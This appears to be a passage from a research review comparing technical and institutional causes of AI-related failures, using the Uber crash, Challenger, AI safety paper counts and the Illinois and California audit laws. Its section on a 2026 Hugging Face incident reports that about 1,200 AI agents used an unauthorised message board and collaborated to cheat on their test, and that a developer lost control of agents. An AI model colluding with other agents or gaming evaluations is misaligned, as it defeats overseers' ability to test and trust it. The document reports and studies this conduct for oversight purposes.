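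### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. This independent federal agency looks for the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

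The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each switch, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along her lane, when she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

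The system calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The system did not warn the person in the driver's seat when that second began. When it ended, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely, and by then it was too late. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was still travelling at 39 miles per hour a fiftieth of a second before it hit the woman.

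Uber relied on a human operator to take over in emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Uber banned phone use and had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and when they did, it was usually because someone had reported a possible violation. From the recordings they watched, they identified 18 offenders between April 2017 and February 2018, fired nine and retrained the rest. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

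Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars. Uber did not have to submit anything to the state's transport department before or during its tests in Tempe, and it submitted nothing.

The table sorts the main problems the NTSB identified by the kind of work that would address them.

| Problem | Kind of problem | What Uber changed or the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|---|
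| Software disregarded the pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her | Technical | Uber made the software keep the path |
| System delayed emergency braking, and would not brake hard merely to soften a crash | Technical | Uber removed both restrictions |
| Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency brakes | Technical | Uber worked with Volvo to keep them on |
| Operator stopped watching the road | Human, with causes in how Uber ran its tests | Uber restored the second operator and added a camera that detects inattention |
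| Nobody at Uber was responsible solely for safety | Institutional, inside the developer | Uber created a safety department; the NTSB told it to finish building a safety management system |
| Arizona did not review plans for tests | Institutional, external | The NTSB recommended that experts review an application before the state grants a permit |
| The federal regulator only invited voluntary safety reports | Institutional, external | The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory and evaluating them |

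The 2016 taxonomy covers the software faults only loosely. Raji and Dobbe classify the crash as unsafe exploration because Uber was collecting data on public roads. But the car, unlike the robot with the wet mop, wasn't trying out actions to see what would happen. The taxonomy has no category for the removal of the second operator or for Arizona's failure to review the tests.

### What the NTSB gave as the cause

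The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Uber crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. The other two contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Raji and Dobbe incorrectly write that the NTSB declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

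The mistake is understandable. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the actions of the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", meaning the safety culture. Raji and Dobbe also write as though managers could already alert operators who needed to react. Before the crash, managers could only review recordings of past drives. Uber added live alerts after the crash.

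More surprisingly, Raji and Dobbe don't mention Arizona's role. A federal agency had named weak state oversight as a factor in a death, which is better evidence that external oversight matters than anything they cite. Safety culture, by contrast, is about how a company runs itself.

The NTSB's ranking of the causes is also open to question. Its report says that people are very poor at monitoring automation and become more complacent as it improves. This operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The website Visual Expert therefore calls it highly surprising that the NTSB named her lapse as the probable cause and Uber's failings as merely contributing factors. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and Kroll and colleagues say that she served as a "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

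Technical changes alone would probably have saved the pedestrian, whatever the main cause of the crash. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on and varied the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a real Volvo and a motorised dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

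The crash therefore had a technical cause and a technical remedy. The NTSB's wider investigation helps explain why Uber hadn't applied the remedy sooner. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own braking system because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and because the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. They might have had a reason to do so earlier if an outside reviewer had asked in 2017 what would happen when the operator looked away.

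The NTSB doesn't prove that such a review would have worked, and it notes that no comprehensive study had examined whether states' rules made testing safer. Pennsylvania's experience is mildly encouraging. After the state published guidance in July 2018, six companies applied for permits, and officials asked all six for more information or clarification before granting them. Rules can also backfire. California required companies to report how often their systems returned control to a human or a human took over, and critics pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the car keep control in riskier situations.

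The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them for a particular change to software. This is only weak evidence that software was unimportant, because Uber had already made its technical changes by the time the report came out. Still, the NTSB judged that the company's organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit.

The other crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss shows that a human failing can have a technical remedy. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck whose white side the system had not distinguished from the sky. The NTSB listed the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was how people engaged with safety features, not how the features worked. But they also quote the NTSB's finding that Tesla's steering-wheel check of driver engagement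 was ineffective. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing a driver's attention.

### Challenger and other disasters

Kroll and colleagues look for the organisational causes of disasters, most of which did not involve AI. They find organisations that underestimated risks, rewarded speed or profit over caution, were always in a rush and suppressed bad news. Some also assumed that safe components would make a safe system, or left operators to take the blame. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. In response, its risk department changed the assumptions in the model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

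The most detailed example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. At televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in the cold. That was a technical cause, and a better seal or a warmer day would have prevented the disaster. But a few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching below the rockets' design temperatures was riskier, and pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch, described a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because it has not yet had visible consequences.

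Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need protected channels and a real ability to affect the decision, as well as permission to object. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality. An AI company's safety team that may criticise a release but can't delay it is in much the same position as the engineers who warned about the cold.

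Challenger is therefore good evidence for institutional measures, but mainly for ones inside the organisation. In two other cases that Kroll and colleagues mention, outsiders were already involved and failed. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators led people to ignore or discount the incidents. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about key differences.

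Anyone who wants more external oversight of AI has to explain why it would work better than the oversight of Boeing did. As part of an answer, Kroll and colleagues propose protecting people who report hazards, as aviation and medicine do, and penalizing companies that ignore documented hazards. They think pressure has to come from outside when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company. But regulators who depend on a company for most of their information could still be misled, as Boeing's were.

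One of their AI examples fits the 2016 taxonomy fairly well. A model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care used the cost of their past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues classify this as poor risk perception because the developers were worried about bias and still missed it. Amodei and colleagues would presumably say that the designers had specified the wrong objective. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second more directly suggests a remedy, such as having the model predict something closer to illness.

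### The attack on Hugging Face

The causes of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are harder to sort because the outsiders who reported on it in August had a much narrower task than the NTSB. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its internal findings on the same day as the outside investigators published theirs, and that some matters were still undisclosed.

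The investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form an independent understanding of how the models had behaved. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Agents also worked together for several days to cheat on the test they had been given.

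These findings are much more about the models than about people, and the obvious responses are technical. Developers could train agents that don't cheat, build more secure test environments and monitor agents more closely. An investigator with a broader remit might ask who approved the test, whether anyone had warned that the environment was unsafe, and whether staff had the authority to stop the test. The answers would help show whether OpenAI's culture was to blame, as California's attorney general has claimed.

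If the NTSB had examined only how Uber's driving system behaved, it would have found that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and delayed braking. It would have had no reason to find out that Uber had removed the second operator or that Arizona had reviewed nothing, and readers of its report might reasonably have concluded that the crash was a software problem.

METR has called for deeper, independent investigations into the root causes of future incidents, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Most of the questions The Decoder reports are about models and safeguards, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether an agent tried to deceive people. Investigators would also ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. That question could lead them to examine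 managers and budgets, but only if they count management decisions as possible root causes.

One defence of the division of labour is that METR's researchers did the part they were best qualified to do. Few people can make sense of the records of more than a thousand AI agents, and a lawyer who spent six days with those records would probably have learned little. This is a good reason for ML researchers to study the agents, but it doesn't settle who will study the company or whether that person will have comparable access.

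OpenAI helped set the terms of the access. Greenblatt notes that it defined which period counted as part of the incident. It could also redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they explicitly note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. By contrast, the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash under a mandate from Congress, not Uber, and published its findings 20 months after the crash.

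Some of what went wrong in 2026 involved the reporting of incidents rather than a fault in any model. It was unclear whether California's law required a report of the hack, and OpenAI allegedly did not disclose most of the times it lost control of agents. Better training might reduce the number of such incidents, but people at the company decide which ones to disclose, within requirements set by legislators.

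### How far the cases can be generalised

Investigators study accidents, so their reports contain little about companies that avoided them. Uber had no safety manager, but other developers may also have had none and never hit anyone. Without knowing how common this was, nobody can tell how much it raised the risk. The same is true of Arizona's rules, under which other companies were also free to test. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to illustrate an argument, and Kroll and colleagues chose disasters in which earlier researchers had already found organisational failures, so neither collection can be used to estimate what share of AI accidents have causes outside the model.

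Investigators' mandates affect what they find. The NTSB is legally required to evaluate how well government agencies promote safety, so it was likely to examine Arizona's role. The outside investigators at OpenAI set out to understand model behaviour, and that is what they reported on. The document that Raji and Dobbe cite for Watson's shortcomings is a review of procurement procedures. A count of the causes identified across such reports would therefore partly reflect who commissioned them.

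Future failures may also be unlike these. Uber's car had no aim that conflicted with its operator's, and a person who looked up in time could have stopped it. Agents that cooperate to get round a test might have conflicting aims, and a person who is watching might not be able to stop them. If the most serious danger is a capable system that pursues the wrong aim, car crashes may lead people to underestimate how much depends on the model. But in several of the older disasters, engineers understood the technical danger and could not get anyone to act on it, and a better understanding of models would not remove that problem.

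Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes how to prevent later ones. This depends on accidents being small enough to learn from. Researchers who worry about a single irreversible catastrophe therefore have good reason to look for faults in models before anything goes wrong. They have the same reason to want outsiders to examine developers in advance, as the NTSB recommended that Arizona do with companies testing self-driving cars.

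## Counts of papers, researchers and funding

Accident reports can give reasons to study outside scrutiny of AI developers, but they can't show how many people study it. Several teams have counted papers to try to measure what AI safety researchers work on, and others have counted staff. These counts cover far more of the field than interviews do. But counting safety papers requires deciding which papers are about safety, and critics and defenders of the technical framing disagree about that.

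### A sample selected for algorithms

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023, they searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations (snowball sampling) from 11 influential papers, including those by Amodei and colleagues and Russell and colleagues. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

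The largest group of papers proposed algorithms and tested them. A typical one might train a model to classify images correctly even when some training examples are mislabeled. About 10% offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without tests. The most common risk was noise and outliers, meaning faulty data and unusual inputs. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research covers a much wider range of harms than its reputation suggests, and their sample supports this.

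The sample also can't show that safety researchers strongly prefer algorithms to institutions, because of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. They dropped any paper whose stated motivation did not include "a clear need for developing safe AI algorithms". A reviewer who applied this rule literally would drop a study of how to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, because its motivation is a need for disclosure. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also dropped papers that were too specific to one application, which could remove a study of how medical regulators inspect diagnostic software. If reviewers remove papers for not being about algorithms, most of the remaining papers will be about algorithms, whatever the field as a whole is like.

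Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't seem to have applied the rule very strictly. Their research questions covered governance recommendations as well as technical methods, and the 383 papers include some philosophical work, such as research on whether an AI system could be a legal person. But we can't tell how many papers on regulation the rule removed.

The screening rule is slight evidence that non-technical oversight gets left out of the scope of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for an inclusive, pluralistic idea of AI safety, yet their criterion refers only to algorithms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this kind of gap between the definitions people profess and the ones they apply. But this is only one rule, written by two people who had to reduce nearly 2,800 papers to a number they could read.

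### Where the counts put governance

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much larger sample to compare AI safety with AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences covered AI, machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers that were not mainly about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 contained both.

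The ethics list includes "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "algorithmic audit". The instructions to the language model define AI safety as "the technical challenges" of making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and mention governance only under ethics. A paper on AI regulation would therefore normally count as ethics even if its author considered it safety research.

Roytburg and Miller built this separate labelling into their method rather than discovering it in the papers. It still provides some evidence, though weak, of how people use the words. They took their keywords from surveys of the two fields and had a graduate researcher from each field check the lists, so the placement of governance probably reflects more than their own opinion. It doesn't show how researchers who study regulation would classify themselves.

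The split between safety and ethics also differs from the split between technical and institutional work. The ethics keywords include "debiasing" and "fairness metrics", and the safety keywords include "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom". An engineer who retrains a hiring model to treat men and women alike would count as an ethics researcher, while a political scientist who studies arms races would count as a safety researcher. Even if the two never work together, we can't infer whether either is interested in outside inspection.

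Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by source instead of by keywords. Their ethics collection contains all 1,770 papers published since 2018 at two conferences, AIES and FAccT. They found no equivalent conference devoted to AI safety, so they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from a list of safety laboratories, institutes and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. The list includes the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so they evidently regard institutes that study governance as part of AI safety. This is evidence against the claim that AI safety leaves governance out of its scope.

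They then drew up a list of remedies for each field, and one of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three remedies. Liability and the reporting of harmful events appear only on the ethics list, where the annotator used them 72 and 16 times. Audits appear on both lists, as "external and internal audits" for ethics (used 153 times) and "risk assessments and audits" for safety (used 150 times). These similar counts may not reflect similar attention to outside audits, because neither category is limited to them and the safety category also covers risk assessments that a developer might carry out on itself.

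The lists of categories can hide research that is in the collection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite P. Wills's 2025 paper "Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers" as an example of safety researchers' work on metascience (research about research), and "On Regulating Downstream AI Developers", by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, as an example of their work on cyberattacks. The safety list had no category for supervision by a regulator, so the annotator presumably used whichever seemed closest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their examples at random from the annotated papers, so other papers may have misleading labels too.

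These two papers are very clear examples of external institutional work, and the safety collection included them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they applied the same exclusion rules as in their earlier review, presumably including the one about safe algorithms. Here the stated rule was narrower than the practice, which is the opposite of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain about.

The 2026 counts suggest that merging safety and ethics, which critics sometimes hope would bring oversight into safety research, might have only a modest effect. About one in six labels from the ethics list concerned governance, accountability and compliance, while two in five concerned fairness and inclusive design, so a merged field would gain more research on biased models than on the regulators of the companies that make them.

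### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to examine whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, excluding anyone with only one paper in their sample. Of the 4,564 remaining authors, 1,233 were purely safety researchers by their keywords, 1,003 were purely ethics researchers, and 2,328 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people from the same community.

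The 83.1% result looks far higher than chance would produce. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors chose their co-authors at random, about 50% of links would join people from the same community. Roytburg and Miller don't give this figure, but it follows from their author counts. Safety authors make up 55% of the combined total and ethics authors 45%, and 0.55² + 0.45² is about 0.5.

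This calculation ignores the mixed authors, who are 51% of the network. The paper does not make clear how they were handled, but its other results give some indication. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety; for ethics, the figure is 68.2%. For every link between the two communities, there are therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. This means about 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, stay within a community. The three percentages fit together exactly if everyone belongs to one of only two groups.

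Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author, whose papers include keywords from both lists, to either safety or ethics. If they had dropped the mixed authors, 100% of collaborations would have been within one group, not 83.1%. A purely safety author has no papers with an ethics keyword, and a purely ethics author has none with a safety keyword. The two can't have written a paper in the sample together, because every paper in it contains at least one keyword from one of the lists. If mixed authors were assigned to one side, someone who had written three papers on reward hacking and two on fairness might count as a safety researcher, and her work with other safety researchers would count as evidence that the communities are closed. That would not fit Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

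The method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are. Authors get their labels from their papers, so a joint paper pushes all its authors towards the same label. For someone with two papers in the sample, one joint paper is half the evidence for which community she belongs to. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, which removes this built-in similarity. Their random baseline is therefore too low, and so is the 50% calculated above. Some of the separation may be real, but the 83.1% doesn't measure how much.

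The claim about bridges between the communities is weaker still. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the results section describes authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4%. So nearly all of this concentration would appear however the field was divided, because in any such network a few prolific people have many co-authors.

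They also found that a chain of at most five links could connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, which suggests some distance between the communities. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could be connected this way, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher.

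A low rate of co-authorship would be weak evidence of exclusion, even if measured perfectly, because a division of labour would also produce few joint papers. Citations might have shown whether the two communities read each other's work, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately left them out.

### Research before and after deployment

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) avoid a narrow definition of safety research by including policy research. Their sample contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords, including "governance" and "oversight", and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model sorted each of these into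 one of eight categories, including policy and governance.

The definition includes policy, so a low count of policy papers can't be the result of leaving policy out of scope. Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and that the companies had consistently given policy and governance low priority. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities, so their choice of topics probably influences what newcomers to the field read.

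The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular topics. For this search they split the credit for each paper, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 22 of about 5,100 papers, or roughly one in 230, mentioned audits, standards for testing or documents such as model cards. A model card is a developer's own description of its model, so the number of papers on *outside* auditors is presumably smaller. However, the search terms did not include licensing, liability or incident reporting.

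These numbers are low enough to make under-investment plausible, but the sample is poorly suited to finding research on oversight. Apart from research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their own websites, it includes only papers with a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "foundation model" in the title or abstract. A law professor writing about the duties of "frontier developers" might not use any of these terms. The sample also leaves out think tanks and all but six universities. The study shows that leading AI companies and a few universities with strong computer science publish little on audits, but it doesn't show whether other institutions make up for this.

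Strauss and colleagues are more interested in how few papers dealt with subjects they consider high-risk, such as medical uses, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers did. They want more research on what happens once people are using a model. This is a good reason to study hospitals and customers as well as laboratories, but deployment doesn't separate technical work from institutional work any better than ethics does. It covers both technical work, such as software that monitors a chatbot, and institutional work, such as a rule that a company needs a licence before releasing one.

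Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to companies' control of data and their commercial incentives, not to how anyone defines safety. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and how the models respond, and most outside researchers can't see them. The companies also have little reason to publish findings that might lead to lawsuits or lost sales, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that developers would rather not discover dangers they can't remove. Strauss and colleagues also blame a concern with existential risk that directs attention to the model, which is closer to the critics' explanation. Their counts can't separate these causes. All four belong to the AI Disclosures Project, so they may be inclined to see disclosure as the remedy, but it is hard to dispute that the companies know far more than outsiders about how people use their products.

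If lack of access to data is the main obstacle to studying deployed systems, broadening the definition of AI safety would produce few new studies of them, but a law giving researchers access might produce many. Weak oversight would then be one reason for the lack of research, although people usually worry that a lack of research leads to weak oversight.

The paper counts use such different rules that they would treat the same work in incompatible ways. One example would be a legal scholar's paper on whether SB 53 should require companies to report near misses.

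| Count | Papers in the sample | What would happen to the paper on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 | Probably excluded, because its motivation is not a need for safe algorithms |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | Ethics, if it appeared at one of the 12 conferences and used a term such as "AI regulation" |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 3,550 | Ethics if it appeared at AIES or FAccT; possibly safety if it came from a listed institute |
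| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 | Safety, under policy and governance, if the author worked at one of the six universities and mentioned language models |

If the scholar published in a law review, as she probably would, the paper might well appear in none of these samples.

### Technical and non-technical staff

Staff counts also include people who seldom publish academic papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. The 2022 version of the post estimated 300 and 100. By these estimates, the non-technical share rose from 25% to about 45% in three years.

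The non-technical estimate comes from a list of 45 organisations with 489 staff, working in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The post also reports that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

The headcount is probably the best numerical evidence that the field does not omit non-technical work from its scope. If people in AI safety thought that only technical work belonged to their field, it would be strange for one of them to describe nearly half of its staff as working on "non-technical AI safety". But that description is the post's, and not necessarily the staff's. Someone at a think tank might say that she works on AI governance and has never worked on AI safety. The headcount is therefore compatible with people labelling the two kinds of work separately,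 as long as they still think of both as part of a common effort.

The post's count of 489 non-technical people is a weak measure of how many work on external oversight, because "non-technical" also includes people who campaign for a treaty between governments or write newsletters about AI risk. The people who study inspection, incident reporting or liability could be a small fraction of the 489. There could also be more of them than the post suggests, because a list of AI safety organisations will miss many who do this work elsewhere, such as regulators' staff, academic lawyers and members of consumer groups.

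The headcount also doesn't show whether there is under-investment, because nothing suggests that the two groups, of 500 and 600 people, should be equal in size. The right size for each depends on how much harm one more person could prevent there. A group of 500 may be far too small if hardly anyone knows how to inspect an AI developer and governments are about to start hiring inspectors, or too large if most of the useful questions about inspection depend on technical methods that don't exist yet.

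The growth since 2022 is a little more informative. Non-technical staff increased fivefold while technical staff doubled, so it is hard to believe that a narrow definition of AI safety has kept everyone away from institutional work in recent years. The critics could still be right that the field would have grown faster or sooner with a broader definition. Earlier growth is plausible because people McLean interviewed recalled that much of the field had long dismissed governance as a dead end.

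The post's non-technical data show faster growth from around 2023, possibly because governments' growing interest in AI created new jobs. But a straight line also fits the data from 2010 to 2025 well, so the change of pace may not mean much. Growth from a base of 100 can also look dramatic when only a few organisations have expanded, and some of the growth may come from a more complete list.

### What spending figures would need to show

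None of these studies measures funding, although claims of under-investment are partly about money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding may be driving much of the conflict between safety and ethics, but leave the question open.

Staff numbers are a poor substitute for funding figures. If every job cost the same, non-technical work would receive about 45% of the spending on staff. But competition among AI companies raises ML researchers' salaries, and their experiments can require a lot of computing power. Technical work could easily take well over half of the money even if funders valued both kinds of work equally. Some non-technical work, such as research with human subjects, is expensive too.

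Funders' own accounts would be better evidence, but they would have the same labelling problem as the paper counts. Suppose a foundation pays for software that lets an outside auditor test a model without being able to copy it. The foundation could reasonably record the grant under technical safety or under governance. If it moved all such grants from one heading to the other, its priorities would appear to have changed even though it was funding the same work.

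Funding counts also depend on which funders a survey covers. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported research by Strauss and colleagues that argues for giving outside researchers and auditors more access to deployed systems. None of these foundations exists mainly to fund AI safety, so a survey of AI safety funders could miss their grants and make oversight look more neglected than it is. A survey of foundations would miss public spending on regulators and the alignment research that companies pay for themselves.

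Even complete funding records would list only funded work, while the charge of under-investment is mainly about work that went unfunded because it did not look like safety work. Some of it would appear in rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish. The rest would leave no record, because a lawyer who assumes that an AI safety fund is for ML researchers never applies.

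## Outside audits in recent laws and company commitments

Legislators who want AI developers audited have to decide who may audit them, what a company must show the auditors, and what happens if the auditors find a problem. These decisions are fairly good evidence of whether outside oversight counts as safety work and what kind of outsider legislators have in mind.

Lawmakers and advocates use the word "safety" for measures that involve outside oversight. Illinois called its 2026 law on AI developers the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. In California, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes his scheme for approving outside verifiers as an "AI safety law". The Omidyar Network (2026) supported that bill and a companion bill on auditors because they would advance "AI safety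 and accountability". The details of the laws are more informative than these labels, because politicians have every reason to use the word "safety" and an outside verifier could still be an engineer who only tests models.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that train the largest models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2028.

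The auditor mainly examines the organisation. Each developer must publish a framework of "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, reviews its safeguards before release, protects the model's weights and makes sure its staff follow the procedures. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people with enough power to implement them. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager, which an auditor with these instructions would probably have noticed.

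The company must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that she needs to query the model to find out whether a promised safeguard works, but she might have to persuade the company that is paying her.

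The audit has important gaps. The developer writes its own framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has kept its commitments, not whether those commitments are adequate, so a developer that promises little can pass more easily. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and disclosures, while the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor could therefore do everything the Act requires without checking whether the developer had reported its incidents. The auditor might still notice a failure to report, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

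A bad finding carries no penalty by itself. The company must publish the report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, but it may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted copy. If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

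Lawyers and policy analysts sometimes describe this audit as more technical than it is. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it an audit of AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists it under "Design and testing standards" and labels it a testing requirement. These are only short summaries, but they suggest that some readers expect an AI safety audit to be a test of a model, even when that is not what the law requires.

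New York's RAISE Act has no such audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act follows the same template as the Illinois law and California's SB 53, with very similar definitions and thresholds. Advocates had wanted third-party audits in the New York and California laws too, but the provision was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In both states the attorney general can sue a developer, but nobody outside the company has a regular duty to check whether what it publishes is true.

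### Who may be an auditor in California

California has instead started to regulate the auditors. It passed two laws in September 2026, and they fall in different cells of the grid.

SB 813 is mostly about outside technical work. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess.

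No developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still want to, because if someone sues it over harm caused by its AI, an audit under the scheme's standards is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. Much of the reason to pay for this technical test would therefore be legal liability. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards. The final law leaves the commission out.

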